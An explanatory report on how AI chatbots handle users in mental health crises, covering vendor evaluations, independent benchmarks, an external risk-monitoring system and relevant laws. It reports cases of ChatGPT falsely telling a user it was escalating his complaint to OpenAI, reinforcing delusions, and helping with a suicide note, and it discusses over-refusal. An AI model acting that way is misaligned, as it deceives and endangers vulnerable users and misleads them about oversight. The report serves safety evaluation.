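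Grief over a lost companion is evidence of attachment, but doesn't by itself show that the relationship was harming the user. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues doesn't show how such a loss affects attached users, although its participants' mood didn't get significantly worse during two weeks without AI. Participants knew they would get ChatGPT back, and they had to be willing to give it up for $40 a week. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a partner would probably have refused.

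## Safeguards, laws and the evidence that they work

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide helpline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that breaks the company's rules.

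ChatGPT already had several layers of protection at that time. Since early 2023 OpenAI had trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm, respond with sympathy and direct people to help. A separate classifier blocked replies that went against this training, with stricter settings for minors. During very long sessions, ChatGPT suggested taking a break. The classifier sometimes rated content as less serious than it was and let through replies it should have blocked.

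Detecting a problem also does little good if no one acts on it. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of conversation in which ChatGPT convinced a man named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in this log. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT falsely assured him that it was escalating the conversation for review by OpenAI.

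### The October 2025 update

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, on 3 October 2025 and published test results later that month. The first two columns of figures show how often replies complied with the company's policy in automated tests. The last column shows how many fewer undesired replies clinicians found from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o.

| Subject of the conversation | GPT-5, August version | GPT-5, October version | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o |
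|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to cause failures, so a score of 91% doesn't mean that 9% of ordinary replies are bad. OpenAI estimates that non-compliant replies in live use fell by 65% for the first two subjects and by about 80% for emotional reliance.

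The automated tests show a much larger improvement than the clinicians saw. On psychosis and mania, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with an earlier version of GPT-5, so the figures needn't match. But OpenAI had reported in August that GPT-5 already did better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so one would expect the clinicians to find the larger improvement.

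Part of the difference may come from what the automated tests measure. In an addendum on the update, OpenAI explains that language models grade replies, mainly on whether they contain anything its policies disallow, so a bland reply can pass without helping anyone. The clinicians also agreed on only 71 to 77% of replies. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* describes the same problem across the industry, where companies rely on experts to rate the safety of replies but the experts rarely agree.

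OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations on a new set of difficult cases in which users ask for instructions for self-harm or suicide. This measures whether ChatGPT withholds dangerous information, not whether it would notice growing despair or question a delusion after a hundred turns. The update also added gentler break reminders and began moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, but OpenAI gave no separate results for either change.

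Independent work supports the claim that GPT-5 was an improvement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested the ChatGPT app and found less sycophancy, escalation and reinforcement of delusions with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, though substantial problems remained. Later GPT models also did better in the replays of real delusional conversations.

### How safety summaries work

In May 2026 OpenAI described a safeguard for risks that become clear only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) calls these notes safety summaries. They work as follows:

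1. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others.
2. The system keeps the note for a limited time, separately from general personalisation and long-term memory.
3. ChatGPT uses the note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern.
4. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to respond to this context by calming the situation, withholding details or suggesting something safer.

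Mental health experts advised on when to create a note, how much earlier conversation to consider and for how long, but OpenAI doesn't give the time limit. For the woman who despaired on Monday and asked about rehoming her cat on Friday, the system would have to detect the risk on Monday, keep the note until Friday and then treat it as relevant to her question.

OpenAI reports the results as percentage improvements in safe responses. In long single conversations, the May updates raised them by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, the gains were 39% and 52%. The post gives no starting rates, which a reader would need to work out how often ChatGPT still fails. If *b* is the starting rate and *g* the relative gain, then

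remaining failure rate = 1 − *b* × (1 + *g*).

A 50% gain would raise a pass rate of 40% to 60%, leaving four failures in ten, or a pass rate of 60% to 90%, leaving one in ten. Because the new rate can't exceed 100%, the old one can't have been above 67%. ChatGPT must have failed at least a third of these long self-harm tests before the update. By the same reasoning, it had failed at least 28% of the self-harm tests across conversations. If OpenAI meant percentage points, these minimums would be higher.

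OpenAI has published actual scores for its voice models, which show how misleading a relative gain can be. These are results from deliberately difficult synthetic prompts, comparing the older Advanced Voice Mode with GPT-Live-1:

| Subject | Older model | GPT-Live-1 | Relative gain | Still failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 57% | 84% | 47% | 16% |
| Emotional reliance | 72% | 91% | 26% | 9% |
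| Self-harm | 72% | 98% | 36% | 2% |

Mental health has the largest relative gain and also the most remaining failures.

OpenAI also had the safety summaries rated in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. If the scale starts at 1, the accuracy score could mean that most summaries contain a small slip, or that about one in six is completely wrong and the rest are perfect. The second would be much worse, because a false summary saying that someone had threatened a relative could affect later conversations.

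### Claude in single messages and whole conversations

Anthropic's results show a wide gap between single messages and longer conversations. Its September 2026 system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, covers Claude Fable 5.1. In the longer tests, another Claude model plays a user with a persona, aims and tactics written by Anthropic's policy experts. The tested model has to respond appropriately throughout. Anthropic reports these results for suicide and self-harm:

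| Model | Single messages, without app instructions | Whole conversations, without app instructions | Whole conversations, with app instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% (± 14) | 100% |

The drop from 99% to 60% could occur even if Claude doesn't get worse as a conversation continues. A model that responds well 95% of the time at each of ten turns gets through all ten only 60% of the time. The longer test also has different criteria and a user who keeps pushing. But Anthropic's reviewers did see some deterioration. Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and the system card lists keeping to such judgements over long conversations as an area for improvement.

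Judging by the margins of error, each Fable result may come from only about 45 conversations. Fable 5 could therefore have a failure rate of several per cent despite its perfect score, and its lead over Fable 5.1 could be chance.

The instructions in Anthropic's own app make a large difference to how Claude responds. Before launch, the company changed them to correct faults its experts had found, such as Claude describing self-harm as an effective way to cope. Other companies can build products on Claude through its API, which lets outside software use the model. These products don't automatically get the same instructions, so two apps running the same model could respond very differently to the same person.

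Anthropic found that Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 were worse in some ways than earlier models at discussing suicide and self-harm, and largely corrected this by changing the app's instructions. In an earlier post, it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86% on conversations about these subjects, Sonnet 4.5 scored 78% and Opus 4.1 scored 56%. Anthropic updates its tests regularly, so comparing these scores with those from 2026 wouldn't show whether its models have improved or got worse.

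### What independent testers found

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit, compared 77 versions of AI models in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with people in crisis. Over 30 clinical experts helped it define 14 kinds of behaviour to look for. Transluce found that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide.

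Many of the remaining failures came when a model treated a person's situation as a practical task. It might help with a farewell note, or with fiction that was evidently about the user's own suicide. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that a single reply increasingly contains both help and harm, such as advice to seek support followed by the requested note. In Sophie Rottenberg's case, ChatGPT recommended professional help for months, then helped her improve the note she left for her parents.

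Transluce found that the consumer apps were not generally safer than the same models through the API, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's results, possibly because Anthropic wrote some of its app instructions to correct the kinds of fault it tests for, while Transluce measured different behaviours. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found large differences between the ChatGPT app and the API, and concluded that API tests alone can't show how chatbots affect people in practice. Transluce's conversations averaged about 20 messages, or ten turns, so they provide little evidence about much longer ones.

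*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to a crisis as a clinician would want. Clinicians wrote the user's messages for 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, along with lists of what a good reply should include. Across 25 models, the median score was 71.4% and the best was 88.4%. The models were good at avoiding both harmful content and moralising, but much worse at calming the situation, where the median was 46.0%.

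Models often recognised a crisis but didn't respond correctly. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model had fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step towards help that the clinician had specified. Most of those replies still offered some way to reach a person, but in 18% of these conversations the final reply offered none.

Scores were lower in conversations with several turns (68.5%) than in those with one (74.2%). The gap may not come from length, because nearly all of the longer conversations had only three turns and they covered different situations from the single-turn ones. Rein and colleagues also collected 20 conversations of about 40 turns in which testers tried to make one Gemini model fail. They recorded a violation in 18, most often sycophancy. Because the testers were trying to cause failures, this result doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

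### Teenagers, Google and Character.AI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the danger is clear only from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI ran them with and without safety context from other conversations, and reports significant gains over earlier models on every set of tests. GPT-6 Astra also did better than its predecessor in all six categories of tests for users under 18. For these users, OpenAI trained it to avoid romantic roleplay and not to present itself as a substitute for real relationships. ChatGPT also encourages teenagers to take breaks and gives parents some control over how their children use it.

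A month later, Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the product failed in five key areas. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI measured improvement over an earlier model, while Common Sense Media judged whether the product was safe enough for teenagers.

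Common Sense Media (2025) assessed several chatbots and found that they overlooked signs of a crisis spread over a conversation, a failure it calls "missed breadcrumbs". Tests of explicit suicidal statements would not detect this weakness. When a teenager urgently needed professional help, the chatbots would explain a physical symptom, get distracted by a detail or keep giving general advice.

Google has given less public detail. It told Axios that it is applying its long-standing approach to crisis support to Gemini, and that Gemini continues to improve. Anthropic told Axios that it uses classifiers to spot signs of crisis and show sources of support during the conversation. Character.AI went further and ended open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18 in November 2025. Teenagers it misidentifies as adults can still have these chats, and the change does not help adults who are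 dependent on a character.

### A safety system outside the model

A company can also add a separate system that monitors the conversation and prompts the model to respond differently when needed. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the digital health company Sword Health, tested one such system in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*. A small classifier processes each new message together with the whole conversation. If it flags a possible risk, a second model checks whether the danger is real or whether the user is exaggerating, speaking figuratively or describing the past. If the second model confirms the risk, the system gives the chatbot a clinical protocol for its next reply.

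The team simulated conversations based on real accounts of mental health problems. Each pair of conversations was identical until the system first confirmed a risk, after which one continued with the protocol and the other without it. Five psychologists judged the replies without being told about the comparison. With the protocol, the estimated chance of an appropriate response to the risk rose from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat and from 28% to 88% for the open model Qwen3.5-27B. The psychologists saw no clear loss of rapport.

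Detection held up in the longer conversations:

| Length | Conversations | Risky ones detected | Safe ones wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 turns | 109 | 91% | 15% |
| 11 to 18 turns | 244 | 92% | 14% |
| 19 turns or more | 47 | 93% | 17% |

These percentages come from the study's results for safe conversations. The row for unsafe conversations probably contains an error, because its figures for each conversation length can't be combined to give the overall result.

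The stable detection rate is encouraging because much other evidence shows models getting worse over several turns. A classifier that examines the whole conversation afresh may be less affected by what the chatbot has already said. But the longest group had only 47 conversations. The system caught every self-harm case among them, but even if all 47 had involved self-harm, that result would be consistent with missing about one in 16 such cases in wider use. Nineteen turns is also short compared with the conversations in the case reports, which ran to hundreds or thousands of messages. The system didn't track risk across sessions either.

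In 35% of the risky conversations, it also raised the alarm late, at least one turn after the psychologists first saw a risk, and in another 8% it never raised it. Psychologists disagreed on the exact turn in more than a third of cases, so some of this delay reflects uncertainty about when a concern becomes a danger.

### False alarms, privacy and refusals

A detector that works well in a study can still produce mostly false alarms in everyday use. On single prompts from a public data set, the same system flagged 88% of the risky ones and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest. Suppose it checked a million users once each, and 0.15% of them were at risk, as in OpenAI's weekly estimate. It would correctly flag 1,320 people and wrongly flag about 20,000, so about one alarm in 16 would be right.

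The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. Asking whether someone is safe does little harm, even if most people who see the question are fine. Calling a parent or the police could be frightening and might stop a person from confiding in anyone again. Areias and colleagues didn't study what happened after false alarms in safe conversations. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preference between ordinary replies with and without safety summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't make everyday replies worse, but not how many people have a mistaken summary.

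Better detection also means examining more of what people say in private. A safety summary may record the most sensitive thing a user has ever typed. Deleting summaries after a short time protects privacy but could remove a warning just before it becomes relevant. In August 2025 OpenAI said that staff review conversations in which people plan to harm others, and may refer an imminent threat to the police. It didn't report self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It was considering a feature that would let people choose a trusted contact in advance, which would reduce the conflict between privacy and safety because the user would decide who could learn of a crisis.

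Refusing to talk can also do harm. Rein and colleagues cite evidence that clinically inadequate refusals discourage people from seeking help. Someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts for the first time may take a standard refusal as proof that the subject is unacceptable. OpenAI's "safe completions" method is meant to avoid this by having the model decline the dangerous part of a request and help with the rest. Rerouting may cause a similar problem if a user notices a sudden change in the chatbot's manner. People as attached to a particular model as Lonnie DiNello was could experience this as a loss when they most need support.

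Companies can measure part of this drawback by counting how often a chatbot refuses harmless questions. Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless questions about suicide and self-harm when it ran without its app instructions, and 0.45% when it ran with them. The improvement in whole conversations justifies that small increase. But the figure counts only refusals, so it doesn't include cold or hurried replies to people in distress.

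### What the laws regulate

Most laws in this area apply based on what a company sells or what it says about its product. Someone who asks ChatGPT to act as a therapist may therefore have less protection than someone who uses an app sold for treatment or companionship.

| Rule | What it regulates | Main requirements | Start | Does it reach a general-purpose chatbot used as a therapist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
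| Illinois therapy law | Providing or advertising therapy | A licensed professional must provide it, and AI may not make treatment decisions alone | August 2025 | Unclear if the company doesn't offer therapy |
| New York companion law | Chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship | A protocol for suicidal thoughts, and reminders that the chatbot is not human | November 2025 | Possibly |
| California SB 243 | Chatbots that can meet social needs over repeated use | A published suicide protocol, disclosure that it is AI, and extra protection for minors | January 2026 | Probably |
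| FDA device rules | Products intended to diagnose or treat a condition | Controls that depend on the risk, often including review before sale | In force before chatbots | Usually not, if the maker doesn't intend it for treatment |
| EU AI Act | AI systems in general | A ban on certain harmful manipulation, and disclosure that the user is talking to AI | February 2025 and August 2026 | Yes, but not as therapy |
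| UK Online Safety Act | Search services and services where users share content | Action against illegal content and protection for children | Main duties from 2025 | Only if it has such features |

Illinois allows licensed therapists to use AI for administrative work and, with conditions, for other support, but they cannot let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. Companies that break the law face fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law seems to apply much more clearly to a Character.AI persona called "Licensed CBT Therapist" than to ChatGPT, whose maker doesn't advertise it as therapy. How it applies is less clear when the user creates the therapist, as Sophie Rottenberg did with Harry.

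New York's law defines a companion as a chatbot designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. It excludes systems designed mainly for purposes such as research or technical assistance, so the maker of a general-purpose chatbot could argue that its product is exempt. The definition in California's SB 243 depends more on what a chatbot can do. ChatGPT probably falls under it, because it can remember people and provide company and isn't used only for customer service or office work.

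New York's law requires a reminder that the chatbot isn't human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. California's law requires a reminder and a suggestion to take a break every three hours for users the company knows are minors. Someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour every night would never see the three-hour reminder. The reminders may also have little effect on attachment, since the teenagers in the Reddit posts studied by Namvarpour and colleagues grieved for companions they knew were artificial.

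A suicide protocol is more directly useful, but only if it activates at the right time. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a web page from the maker of a well-being app, cites a test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require companies to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. These reports won't show how many people the protocols missed or whether anyone got help. The law also lets people harmed by a violation sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

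The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, whose advice isn't binding, discussed what evidence and monitoring generative AI mental health devices should need. At that time the FDA had not authorised any such devices. An app sold for "wellness" can stay outside the device rules if it makes no medical claims and poses little risk, even when people use it for serious problems.

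Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* calls the market for these apps unregulated and unstable. It rates Wysa, which has 6 million users and accepts children from age 13, as an unacceptable risk. In the tests, Wysa joined in sexual games with personas aged 13 and celebrated signs of disordered eating. An app built for mental health therefore doesn't necessarily have better safeguards than a general-purpose chatbot.

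US federal action on companion chatbots began in September 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google's parent company and Character.AI, to explain how they test for and limit harm to children. The order did not require particular safeguards. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill introduced in October, would have barred minors from using AI companions.

The EU's ban on manipulation covers techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It could apply to a companion chatbot that exploits a vulnerable user, but this would be hard to prove. The duty to tell people they are talking to AI is easier to enforce, but it does less for someone who already knows. A chatbot intended for treatment must also meet medical device rules in the EU and the UK. The UK's Online Safety Act does not cover some one-to-one chatbots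 that neither search the web nor let users share content. In February 2026 the British government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots.

### State lawsuits and professional guidance

States can also act under existing laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that the eight states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it wasn't. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

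Unlike the suits brought by bereaved families, these address what OpenAI told the public as well as harm to particular people. The company's admission about long conversations could matter to both sides, because it shows that OpenAI disclosed a weakness but also raises the question of what the company knew before August 2025. No court has yet decided whether the states' claims are true.

The American Psychological Association's health advisory, APA (2025), covers a use that many laws leave out. It applies to chatbots and wellness apps that people use for mental health support, whatever the maker intended. The APA advises against using them as a substitute for care from a qualified professional. This advice is sensible given the trial evidence, but it is less helpful to people who can't see a professional.

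APA's *Discussing AI use in therapy* also advises clinicians on what to know about patients who use chatbots for emotional support and how to raise the subject. A therapist could ask what the patient discusses with a chatbot, how often, and whether they have told it anything they have told no one else. Sophie Rottenberg might not have answered that last question honestly, but it would have given her a chance to talk about what she had told only ChatGPT.
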